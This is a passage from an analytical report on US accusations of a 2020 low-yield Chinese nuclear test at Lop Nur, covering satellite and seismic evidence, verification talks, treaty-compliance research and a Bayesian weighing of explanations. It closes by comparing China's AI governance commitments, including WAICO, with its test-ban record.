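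Outsiders also don't know exactly where to look. On 17 February 2026 Yeaw said the explosion occurred "right near" the test site, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). Six days later he placed it at the testing grounds, according to a summary of his speech by VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre. The seismic data are too imprecise to show which location is correct. If the United States named the tunnel it suspects, analysts could search every satellite company's archives for pictures of it.

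### Tunnels, roads and shafts since 2017

Construction at Lop Nur began before the alleged test. ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo, reported in June 2024 that images from 2017 showed China building and renovating facilities there. Optical images showed new horizontal tunnels by 2021 at the latest. The study also found possible construction in the area of the old vertical shafts. Its history of the site is unreliable, since it dates China's move to underground testing to 1992, more than twenty years too late, but this does not affect its findings from the images.

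The new tunnel became widely known through NPR's *A New Tunnel Is Spotted At A Chinese Nuclear Test Site* (2021). The American company AllSource Analysis had found what looked like a tunnel under construction, along with new roads, in images from the satellite company Planet. Renny Babiarz of AllSource linked the work to areas that had supported past nuclear tests, but said the tunnel's purpose was far from clear.

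A year later the Japanese newspaper Nikkei described power cables, a building that could store high explosives, and unpaved roads leading out from a command post. Free Malaysia Today's *Satellite photos show China’s new nuclear test site in Xinjiang* (2022) reprints the article. An unnamed AllSource expert told Nikkei that the power line and roads now connected the old facilities in the west to possible new test areas in the east, so that China could carry out "nuclear-related tests anytime". The expert was judging what the site could support and offered no evidence of a plan to use it.

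In December 2023 The New York Times published Babiarz's findings on deep vertical shafts. He argued that explosions in them could speed up work on new types of weapon, according to The San Juan Daily Star's reprint, *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests*. A summary by the Indian broadcaster NDTV includes the company Maxar's images of shafts and tunnels cut into hillsides. By February 2026 analysts had seen three tunnels being excavated and drilling rigs 30 metres tall, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). Babiarz told Science that two shafts dug in the past few years were "most likely" for tests that produce a nuclear yield.

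The Tokyo study agrees with the press reports on the main points, so it is well established that China has been digging and drilling. The interpretation of this work depends much more on one source, Babiarz. He or his company supplied the analysis for NPR, Nikkei and The New York Times, and the judgment on the shafts in Science. The independent experts who shared his concerns in 2023 had examined the same images and his reading of them.

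The State Department's earlier concerns about excavation at Lop Nur were probably based in part on satellite images, according to Arms Control Wonk (2023), a blog on nuclear weapons. Those concerns and these images may therefore be the same evidence reported twice.

Most of the works also appeared after June 2020, so they are not evidence of what happened that month. They are more relevant to DiNanno's other claim, that China is preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

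### Why the works fit both kinds of experiment

Arms Control Wonk said the tunnelling could be meant to support subcritical experiments or to keep the site ready for nuclear tests. For either kind of test, engineers seal plutonium, chemical explosives and instruments in an underground chamber and detonate the explosives. Satellites cannot detect whether a self-sustaining chain reaction follows.

| Works visible from above | Use in a subcritical experiment | Use in a banned test |
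|---|---|---|
| Horizontal tunnel | Contains the blast and the plutonium dust | The same, and access to a cavity for decoupling |
| Power line and roads | Instruments, ventilation, supplies | The same |
| Explosives store | Charges that shock the plutonium | Charges that set off the device |
| Deep vertical shaft | Access to chambers below | A burial place for a device |

The shafts give the best support for the suspicion. At their Nevada site, American engineers used a rule of thumb for how deep to bury a device so that the rock would contain it:

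depth in metres = 122 × ∛*Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. An explosion of 5 tons needs only about 21 metres, one of 300 tons about 82 metres, and one of 100 kilotons about 570 metres. A shaft several hundred metres deep is therefore much deeper than a very low-yield test requires. But the engineers seldom went shallower than about 180 metres, whatever the yield, and the United States carries out its subcritical experiments in tunnels nearly 300 metres down, which workers reach by shaft. A shaft that serves a laboratory needs a hoist and stays open for years, while a hole for a single test gets filled in once the device is at the bottom. Repeated images of the two shafts could help to tell the difference.

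Even digging a shaft for a nuclear test would not violate the treaty, which prohibits explosions but not preparations for them. The United States keeps its own site ready to resume testing. According to Arms Control Wonk, Russia and probably China suspect the United States of much the same things it suspects them of.

Independent evidence supports the lawful explanation. In 1999 the State Department said that China had started a programme at Lop Nur to evaluate the safety and reliability of its weapons, and the US National Academies suggested that it would include subcritical tests. According to Arms Control Wonk (2009), the best evidence of such tests was in a paper by the seismologist Mark Fisk that located explosions at the site by combining seismic records with satellite images. Science reports that China also appears to be building a large laser fusion complex in Sichuan province, similar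 to the American one where weapons scientists simulate thermonuclear conditions. A country would want such a complex if it expected to do without nuclear explosions, but also if it planned to test.

An experiment can also become a nuclear explosion by accident. CSIS lists this among four possible explanations if a test did take place, along with making warheads safer, improving designs, and learning how a decoupled test registers on instruments. In December 1957, an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced the evacuation of much of Yucca Flat in Nevada. If something similar happened in a Chinese tunnel, the accusation of a nuclear explosion would be correct, but the explosion would not show that the army deliberately broke its commitments.

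### Seismic stations closer to Lop Nur

On 23 February 2026 Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that China had made its testing hard to monitor. He said that during talks, which the Associated Press report does not date, China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. The Chinese ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that China had "never" violated the test ban treaty, but he did not address the stations in the remarks quoted by the Associated Press.

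Under the treaty, the United States hosts a primary seismic station at Mina, Nevada, 200 to 250 kilometres from the American test site. China's nearest certified seismic station to Lop Nur is about 1,400 kilometres away, and the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan is about 720 kilometres away. But the United States accepted the treaty's list of stations in 1996, so China breaks no promise by declining to add one.

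A closer station could detect much smaller explosions. Seismic waves weaken roughly with the square of the distance, so a station 240 kilometres from Lop Nur, a third as far away as Makanchi, would record waves about nine times stronger than Makanchi does. If the background noise were the same, it could detect a coupled explosion about nine to nineteen times smaller, depending on which relation between magnitude and yield applies at such low yields.

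China may already have the recordings needed to settle much of the doubt about 22 June 2020. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to outsiders, and Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists "surely have such data sets". Those records would show the event from directions that the Makanchi recording does not cover. Foreign scientists could reasonably worry that China had selected or altered the data, but they could check the timing and shape of the waves against the Makanchi record. If the event was harmless, China would lose little by releasing a day of old recordings. Its failure to do so counts slightly against China, though governments that guard their test sites are usually reluctant to release anything.

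For tests of a few kilograms, even nearby seismometers would not be enough without radiation detectors like those Hruby proposed in 2023.

### Confidential talks on sensors

At the Hudson Institute in February, Michael Gordon of The Wall Street Journal asked Yeaw whether the United States had raised its suspicions with China and whether scientists could help resolve them. Gordon mentioned the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet teams measured a nuclear test at each other's sites in 1988. Yeaw said Washington had sent cables to China and Russia. He thought future talks on strategic stability might cover testing and "some means of verification".

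Such talks were under way by September, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Kommersant's article *WSJ*. American and Chinese officials had met on the sidelines of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed China to respond to the accusation of low-yield testing at Lop Nur and proposed radiation sensors, seismic instruments and advance notice of ballistic missile launches. The two sides were to meet again in October. Kommersant does not report that China agreed to any of this, and it repeats China's categorical denial of violations.

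Permanent radiation sensors at Lop Nur would go further than the test ban treaty, which allows inspections after a suspicious event but puts no instruments inside test sites. China could therefore support the treaty in good faith and still turn the proposal down. If it accepted, outsiders would learn more about its conduct than from ratification alone.

### Visits to nuclear sites

On 6 October 2026 CNN reported that the United States and China had also discussed letting officials visit each other's nuclear sites. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, which carried the report, describes the discussions as informal and preliminary. According to one source, Chinese officials raised the idea first, in meetings earlier in the year. The two sides talked about visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the United States was open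 to discussing test sites. Trump and Xi did not take up the idea when they met in September. The two governments had not reached an agreement when Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* reported the talks.

China's part in starting the conversation is new and somewhat encouraging, but only a single anonymous source has described it. A former American official told CNN that China often makes such offers before a summit to build goodwill. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said that China had historically treated nuclear talks as a way to win concessions over Taiwan, but he still called the visits "a potential glimmer of hope".

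The value of visits would depend on where visitors went and what they could bring. A tour of the tunnels at Lop Nur could confirm their size and layout, but visitors would need instruments to determine what had taken place there. Touring a laboratory would show nothing about the site. In its analysis of the satellite images, CSIS suggested reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, Nevada and Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site. It described the visits as limited in scope.

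Visitors with instruments could learn much more, even six years after the event. Sensors described in Science can detect hidden cavities from the surface by measuring small changes in gravity and in the ground's electrical resistance. Inspectors could also take samples from a chamber's walls. By a rough calculation, a nuclear explosion of 5 tons splits about a quarter of a gram of plutonium and leaves some ten milligrams of caesium-137, whereas a subcritical experiment leaves almost none. Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so most of it would still be there. But the samples would have to come from the right chamber, and China would choose which ones to open, so finding no caesium in one tunnel would not rule out a nuclear explosion elsewhere at the site.

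An American official told CNN that Washington was also preparing a proposal to verify that no low-yield testing takes place at nuclear sites. Washington might send it to the other four recognised nuclear powers before the end of the year. The official did not make clear what equipment it would involve.

### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The first three points deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise that their countries will hold talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear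 weapons.

The declaration does not mention nuclear testing, the test ban treaty, sensors or site visits. It sets no date or place for the dialogue and no limit on anyone's arsenal. The talks on nuclear risks could cover testing if all three agreed. The promise of three-way talks is also more than Xi offered in September, when he left no opening for a three-way agreement, according to an American official quoted by CNN. But reducing risks can mean hotlines and launch notices, which would not restrict China's build-up or its test site. On testing, the declaration is much weaker than the five powers' 2016 statement, which at least identified nuclear explosions as something to avoid.

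### The detention of Youlin Chen

Better data are of little use unless people are free to study them, and China is holding an American who did this kind of work. Youlin Chen, a Boston-area seismologist who was born in China and became a US citizen in 2011, studied how to identify underground nuclear tests from seismic records. Reuters broke the news of his detention in July 2026, citing his wife, US lawmakers and two groups that campaign for detained Americans. AsiaOne carried the report as *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026).

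The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied any "wrongful detention" of the US scientist Youlin Chen but did not deny that China was holding him, according to CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained* (2026). Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun later said that the American was suspected of endangering China's national security and breaking its laws, but gave no details (Outlook India's *Who Is Youlin Chen?*). The US government has designated Chen wrongfully detained, which gives his case high diplomatic priority.

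Most of the rest comes from his family and Global Reach, an American group that advises them. Global Reach says state security agents detained him in November 2024 during a trip to see his parents in Beijing, and that he faces an espionage charge. It also says he had worked as a contractor for the State Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, often with Chinese colleagues (Tang (2026), in *Family says US seismologist has been detained in China*). His wife, Yufang Rong, also a seismologist, says interrogators questioned him about his research more than 100 times and that he saw no lawyer for 13 months. She says his work was public and never classified. China has published no evidence for its suspicions, so outsiders cannot judge them.

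The link to Chinese testing is weaker still. Global Reach claims that some in the US government suspect China arrested Chen because of its own secret tests, and suggests that his knowledge could help China evade American detection methods. Antena 3's *Un seismolog american e arestat în China de doi ani*, a Romanian account of BBC reporting, repeats these claims but adds that it is unclear whether his research was related to China's programme. His published work concentrated on North Korea. A December 2020 study used seismic data from across Asia, some of it recorded in China, to analyse North Korea's six tests. China might have been interested in him because of that work, his American military funding or something else. The arrest is therefore poor evidence that China tested in 2020.

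Chen's treatment may do more damage to cooperation. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts warned that it could deter other academics from working with Chinese colleagues. That would matter for Lop Nur, because the seismologists best able to interpret Chinese recordings are those who have worked with Chinese data. Some joint research continues, at least on North Korea. In September 2026, South Korean and Chinese researchers published a joint study of how the North's nuclear tests had reactivated faults, according to the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

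Seoul Shinmun reports that Trump said on 30 September he had asked Xi to release Chen when they met in Washington the week before. Trump had first raised the case on a trip in May, without result, though a Chinese pastor whose release he requested on the same trip reached the United States in July. No release, trial or verdict for Chen appears to have been reported since.

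## Whether signatures predict conduct: studies of treaties

Until outsiders can place instruments or inspectors at Lop Nur, they have to judge China's restraint partly by its signature of the test ban treaty. The record of other states seems to justify this, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since September 1996 and none of them has signed. But India refused to sign because it wanted to keep its nuclear option, so the treaty may only have separated the states that meant to test from those that did not. Political scientists have argued for thirty years about how to tell whether a treaty restrains its members or attracts states already willing to comply.

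### Why compliance is usually high

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to comply with treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove this by counting cases. They argue that governments negotiate treaties that suit them, save effort by following a settled rule and feel some obligation to obey the law. When a state fails to comply, they think the cause is usually unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to put a promise into practice. They therefore prefer help and discussion to punishment.

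Part of China's record fits this account, because Chinese and American officials could sincerely disagree about what counts as a nuclear explosion. China's delay in connecting its monitoring stations fits less well, because it had the money and skill to connect them sooner.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but reject the optimistic conclusion. States often write treaties that ask little more of them than they would have done anyway, and keeping such a treaty is no evidence of how they would treat a demanding one. The paper defines a treaty's depth as how far it moves a state from what it would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it takes a stronger threat of punishment to make them comply.

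The test ban probably constrains China more now than it did in 1996. China gave up little by signing then, but it gives up more if it now wants new warhead designs. Thirty years of keeping an easy promise is weaker evidence about whether China would keep a difficult one, and the length of the record matters less than whether China ever wanted to test during it.

However, Herzog (2025) points out in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that giving up nuclear weapons and related activities has disadvantages for every state, because none can foresee its security needs decades ahead. Even a state with no plan to test gives up the option of testing later. China gave up less than the states that ratified, since a state that has only signed can leave more easily.

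The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, goes further than Downs and his colleagues, arguing that hostile states will not limit the capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington avoids confronting violators in order to protect the negotiating process. If that is right, more violations have occurred than have been made public. But Washington has publicly voiced suspicions about Chinese testing since 2019, on mostly circumstantial evidence. The claim about critical capabilities is also hard to test, because its defenders can always say afterwards that whatever a state gave up was not critical.

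### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

The best-known attempt to separate the two explanations with statistics concerns the currency rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members may keep old currency controls under a transitional clause until they accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. As *The Legalization of International Monetary Affairs* (2000) describes, members that accept the article must use a single exchange rate and leave payments for trade and other current business unrestricted. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without accepting these duties, which makes Article VIII an unusually good parallel to a treaty that a state has signed but not ratified.

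Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, recorded which IMF members had accepted Article VIII and which restricted payments in each year from the late 1960s into the 1990s. Governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for economic conditions. They also tended to commit and comply when their neighbours did. She attributes the pattern mainly to reputation, since investors and trading partners notice a broken promise. She finds little sign that pressure from the IMF caused it.

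Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments choose when to accept Article VIII. A finance ministry that is confident it can keep payments free will accept it, and that confidence does not appear in any data set. Her method uses one equation for the decision to commit and another for later conduct, and lets unmeasured causes affect both. After allowing for those causes, she found that the legal commitment had little effect on conduct. On her account, acceptance mainly screens for states that were already likely to keep payments free.

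Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not disprove constraint. They also argued that von Stein's method depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured causes are distributed. Using matching, which compares countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, they found a substantial effect, close to the one Simmons had first reported.

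Neither side can fully answer the other. Matching works only if the researcher has measured everything important, which von Stein doubts, and her alternative relies on assumptions about what was not measured. Even if von Stein is right, governments that accept Article VIII are still less likely to impose restrictions, so acceptance can help an outsider predict conduct that it does not cause. But a commitment that only reflected a government's earlier preferences gives no protection once those preferences change.

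China's acceptance of the IMF's Article VIII shows how hard the timing is to interpret. China merged its exchange rates in 1994, lifted the main remaining controls on current payments in 1996 and accepted the article on 1 December of that year, ten weeks after signing the test ban treaty. In both cases it changed its conduct before it made the commitment. A study that dated each commitment from signature or acceptance would attribute both changes to screening. Yet China had known for years that a test ban was coming, and it may have stopped testing in July 1996 because the treaty was nearly finished. If so, the negotiations constrained China before it signed.

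Findings about currency controls may not carry over to nuclear tests. Traders quickly notice restrictions on payments, and the IMF lists them every year, so compliance is visible and traders punish breaches. But a nuclear explosion of a few tons at Lop Nur might go unnoticed.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to the subject. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu collected 13 statistical studies of the relationship between membership and the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

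Their own 2016 study used yearly data on which countries were pursuing nuclear weapons. To deal with screening, they estimated how inclined each state was to join treaties in general and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. States that ratified were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is the strongest statistical evidence that a nuclear treaty changes behaviour, but so few countries have ever had a weapons programme that a handful of cases can shift the result.

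CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two ways the treaty could limit the spread. It gives states information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and it strengthens domestic opponents of a weapons programme. The information comes largely from compulsory inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and no country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to them. The test ban treaty has no compulsory inspections yet. Domestic opponents also have limited influence in China, where neither the courts nor the press can hold the army to a promise.

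The results do not apply directly to China either. They concern states that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power, so it gave up nothing that a study of proliferation could measure.

### Signing compared with ratifying

Studies of compliance usually compare states that have ratified a treaty with all the others, which puts China among the outsiders. Research on why states join sometimes treats signature separately. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* grades 197 states by their commitment to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether:

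| Step taken | States | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 68 | 1.00 |
| Signed only | 27 | 0.67 |
| Voted for adoption only | 40 | 0.33 |
| None of these | 62 | 0 |

The score of 0.67 reflects a judgment that a signatory is more in the treaty than out of it, and is not based on observed conduct. The finding about why states joined is more useful. Pressure from regional neighbours helped to explain who joined, but only among states that had already made non-proliferation commitments and would not feel less secure after joining. For the 44 states that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, security came first. China belongs to that group, so its signature is what we would expect if it saw little military disadvantage in signing in 1996. If, as Johnston argues, China gave up something valuable for the sake of status, it would be an exception.

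The test ban treaty's record gives little reason to think that states that ratified it are less likely to test than states that only signed. None of the five Annex 2 states that have signed but never ratified, including China, has declared a test since signing. Russia had already ratified when the United States accused it in 2019 of conducting tests with a nuclear yield, the same suspicion that China now faces.

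### Why a state might refuse to be watched

States that want an agreement may still refuse the inspections that would make it credible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If it is severe, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

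The requirement for deterrence reduces to a short formula if we leave out the direct cost of arming and the lower value of future gains:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides together compared with having no agreement. *G* is what success would be worth to the cheater compared with being caught. If λ is 0.1 and *G* is twice *S*, a detection chance of 11 per cent is enough. If *G* is five times *S*, the chance must be at least 44 per cent, and if *G* is ten times *S*, detection must be certain.

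Under a test ban, the gain from cheating and the chance of detection both rise with yield. A secret test of a few kilograms teaches a designer little, so weak monitoring may be enough. Tests of several hundred tons are much more useful, and if decoupling works in the rock at Lop Nur, they could also be hard to detect. Better monitoring is most needed for tests of this size. A treaty that is not in force offers China little, so *S* is small and deterring cheating requires a higher chance of detection.

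The history of test bans fits the theory. In the early 1960s American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests. Soviet officials regarded such inspections as a cover for spying. The 1963 treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it issued a declaration that likewise warned against espionage in the name of verification.

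Such fears can be genuine. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections of his palaces and security service would help the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

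How severe the trade-off would be at Lop Nur depends on the instrument.

| Monitoring | What it could reveal about tests | What else it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic station about 240 km away | Much smaller explosions than Makanchi can detect | Mine blasts, large conventional explosions |
| Seismometers at the site | Most explosions, including lawful ones | Dates and sizes of weapons experiments |
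| Radiation detector beside an experiment | Whether a chain reaction sustained itself | Possibly the design of the experiment |
| Inspectors in the tunnels | Leftover fission products | Layout, equipment, the state of the programme |

A seismic station 240 kilometres away would compromise very little of China's secrecy, because the ground motion it recorded would be almost useless to an attacker. If China refused one, as Yeaw says it did, that refusal is harder to justify under the theory than keeping foreigners out of its tunnels would be.

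China could still have refused for reasons unrelated to hidden tests. The model assumes that the monitored state gets something in return, but an American request for an extra station outside the treaty may have offered nothing. A closed government also loses more from the same degree of openness, because much that is public in the United States is secret in China. China might want to keep even the timing of its lawful experiments secret.

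Two Americans have proposed that a third party check compliance and report only whether a state is complying. The CTBTO is a third party, but it does not protect China in this way because it sends its raw data to every member state, including the United States. A better model may be the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Negotiations had stalled over inspections anywhere at any time, until the two sides agreed on access to fewer places and a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Engineers could similarly use a sealed detector in a tunnel to show only whether a sustained chain reaction took place. They would still have to prove to both governments that the detector could be trusted.

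### Weighing three explanations with numbers

None of these studies gives a probability that China is keeping the ban, but a simple calculation can show which facts would change one. Take three possibilities, only one of which can be true:

- **Restraint:** China has not tested since 1996, intends to keep the ban and is waiting for the United States to ratify.
- **Image:** China has not tested either, but it values the signature mainly for its reputation and would drop the ban if it needed to test.
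- **Covert testing:** China has carried out at least one secret nuclear explosion since it signed.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Each explanation starts with a probability. For each new fact, we multiply that probability by the chance of seeing the fact if the explanation were true, then rescale the three results to add up to 100%. All the numbers are illustrative guesses. The last column gives the rounded probabilities of restraint, image and covert testing, in that order.

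| Fact | If restraint | If image | If covert testing | Result, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | | | | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| No large test since 1996 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 46 / 44 / 10 |
| Promise to ratify dropped after 2017 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 37 / 52 / 12 |
| Late stations, data stoppage of 2018 and 2019 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26 / 61 / 14 |
| No closer station, no recordings released | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 22 / 61 / 17 |
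| Accusation of 2026, with the signal of 2020 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 17 / 48 / 34 |

The absence of large tests, which China's defenders cite most often, is very weak evidence of restraint, because a government testing in secret would also avoid explosions that the whole world could detect. The dropped promise and the late stations count against restraint, but they don't help distinguish a government concerned with its image from one hiding tests, since both would find delay convenient.

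The US accusation affects the estimated probability of covert testing more than any other evidence, but the figures assigned to it are the least certain. In the table, the United States is assumed to make such a charge half the time if China had tested and a fifth of the time if it had not. The lower figure allows for a political motive or an honest mistake. Analysts who search years of recordings from a region with many earthquakes will eventually find a small one that looks like an explosion at a single station. If the charge were equally likely whether or not China had tested, the probability of covert testing would stay at 17 per cent.

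The starting guess matters as much. If the initial probability of covert testing is 20 per cent instead of 10, and each of the other possibilities gets 40, the final probability of covert testing is 54 per cent. A reader who starts out trusting the Chinese army a little less would therefore conclude from the same evidence that a secret test is more likely than not.

The table also treats each fact as independent, which exaggerates their combined weight. One cautious decision in Beijing might explain both the missing promise and the slow stations. Leaving out the promise for that reason raises the final figure for restraint from 17 to 24 per cent.

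A report of leaked radioactive gas would be much stronger evidence about secret testing than the lack of one. Suppose a secret test had a one in ten chance of leaking gas that somebody then reported, and there was a one in a hundred chance of a false report if no test took place. A report would then raise the probability of secret testing from 34 to 84 per cent, while the lack of one would lower it only to 32 per cent.

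China's answer to the American proposal for radiation sensors at Lop Nur would work in a similar way. If the chance that China accepts is 40 per cent under the restraint explanation, 15 per cent under image and 5 per cent under covert testing, acceptance would cut the probability of a past secret test from 34 to 11 per cent. Refusal would raise it only to 39 per cent, because refusal is likely under all three explanations.

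### The limits of one case

Even with better data, it would be hard to learn from one country. Nobody can observe a China that refused to sign in 1996, so nobody can say what the signature changed. China's testing moratorium has also been in place since 1996, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Jiang Zemin's government had a small arsenal and strongly wanted acceptance abroad when it signed, while Xi Jinping's is expanding the arsenal, so evidence about Jiang's government only partly applies to Xi's.

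The United States has also signed the treaty without ratifying it and stopped testing, although it has far more warheads. The two rivals' similar behavior suggests, though weakly, that much of China's conduct comes from a situation they share, in which neither urgently needs to test and each fears that the other would follow. If so, the signature may be a poorer guide to China's conduct alone than to the conduct of both countries while neither resumes testing.

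As long as China has no strong reason to test, its conduct also fits both explanations, restraint and image. Times when it did have a reason are better evidence. The clearest case so far came in May 1998, when India tested five devices and its prime minister cited China as a reason in a letter to President Clinton. Pakistan tested within weeks. China kept its moratorium, even though an open rival had just given it an excuse to test. But China had recently finished its own series of tests, had a far more advanced arsenal than India's, and had little to gain from another test.

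## China's AI commitments beside its test ban record

One treaty is limited evidence of how a state will treat the next one. China's promises about artificial intelligence are newer and much looser than the test ban treaty, but there are enough of them to compare with its test ban record. Between February 2023 and November 2026, governments produced eleven texts or understandings on AI that China either joined or declined after taking part. It accepted eight, though the only source for one of these acceptances is an American account. Only one of the eight is a treaty.

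### What China has joined

Most of the texts come from two series of meetings. Britain began one, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the later summits. The other, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023 and moved to Seoul and then A Coruña, Spain.

| Text or understanding | China | United States | Binding? | Can outsiders check it? |
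|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joined | Joined | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Stayed out | Joined | No | No |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Stayed out | Joined | No | No |
| Human control over nuclear use, Lima, November 2024 | Joined | Joined | No | No |
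| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Joined | Stayed out | No | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out | No | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Joined | Joined | No | No |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Ratified | Stayed out | Yes, once in force | Listed functions include no checks |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Joined | Joined | No | Each side would choose what to report |
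| Human involvement in major military actions, November 2026 | Joined, by the American account | Joined | No | No |

At Bletchley, China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that governments should study the risks together. Six months later China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' more specific statement, in which the signatories agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a system's risks would be severe. Likewise, China accepted the short, general text on military AI in 2023 but not the more detailed one in 2024.

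China signed the Paris statement, which put inclusion and sustainability first. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. In New Delhi, both China and the United States endorsed the closing declaration, along with more than eighty other governments and organisations. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and China and the United States did not.

The last column of the table is nearly empty for every government, so it is not evidence about China in particular. No summit statement sets up a secretariat to collect data or a procedure for asking a signatory to explain itself, so the statements contain no checks for China to avoid.

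### A treaty ratified in 113 days

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese project with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

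On 6 November, 113 days after signature, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the WAICO agreement in a one-sentence decision (Beijing Daily, 2026). The government sent the test ban treaty to the same legislature in 1999, and it is still pending there 27 years later. The WAICO ratification confirms that the legislature acts quickly when the leadership wants it to.

China was the first member to ratify. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 9 November that this showed its "sincere will and firm commitment", according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). He had reason to stress the speed, since China proposed the organisation and will host it. Russia followed within two weeks. The Russian state news site Vesti reported that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the Foreign Ministry to notify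 Beijing, which keeps the agreement's official records. The Russian accounting site Klerk gives 26 November as the date of both Russia's decree and the agreement's entry into force, and may have confused the two.

China gave up very little by ratifying the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions restricts what a member may build or lets anyone inspect it. Analysts describe WAICO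 as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

WAICO could take on more later. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iranian delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Neither request involves members checking on each other. Even if WAICO gained inspectors, they would work from Shanghai for an organisation the United States has not joined, so their reports on Chinese laboratories would have little influence in Washington.

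The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is also a binding treaty, but China took no part in negotiating it.

### The understandings with Washington

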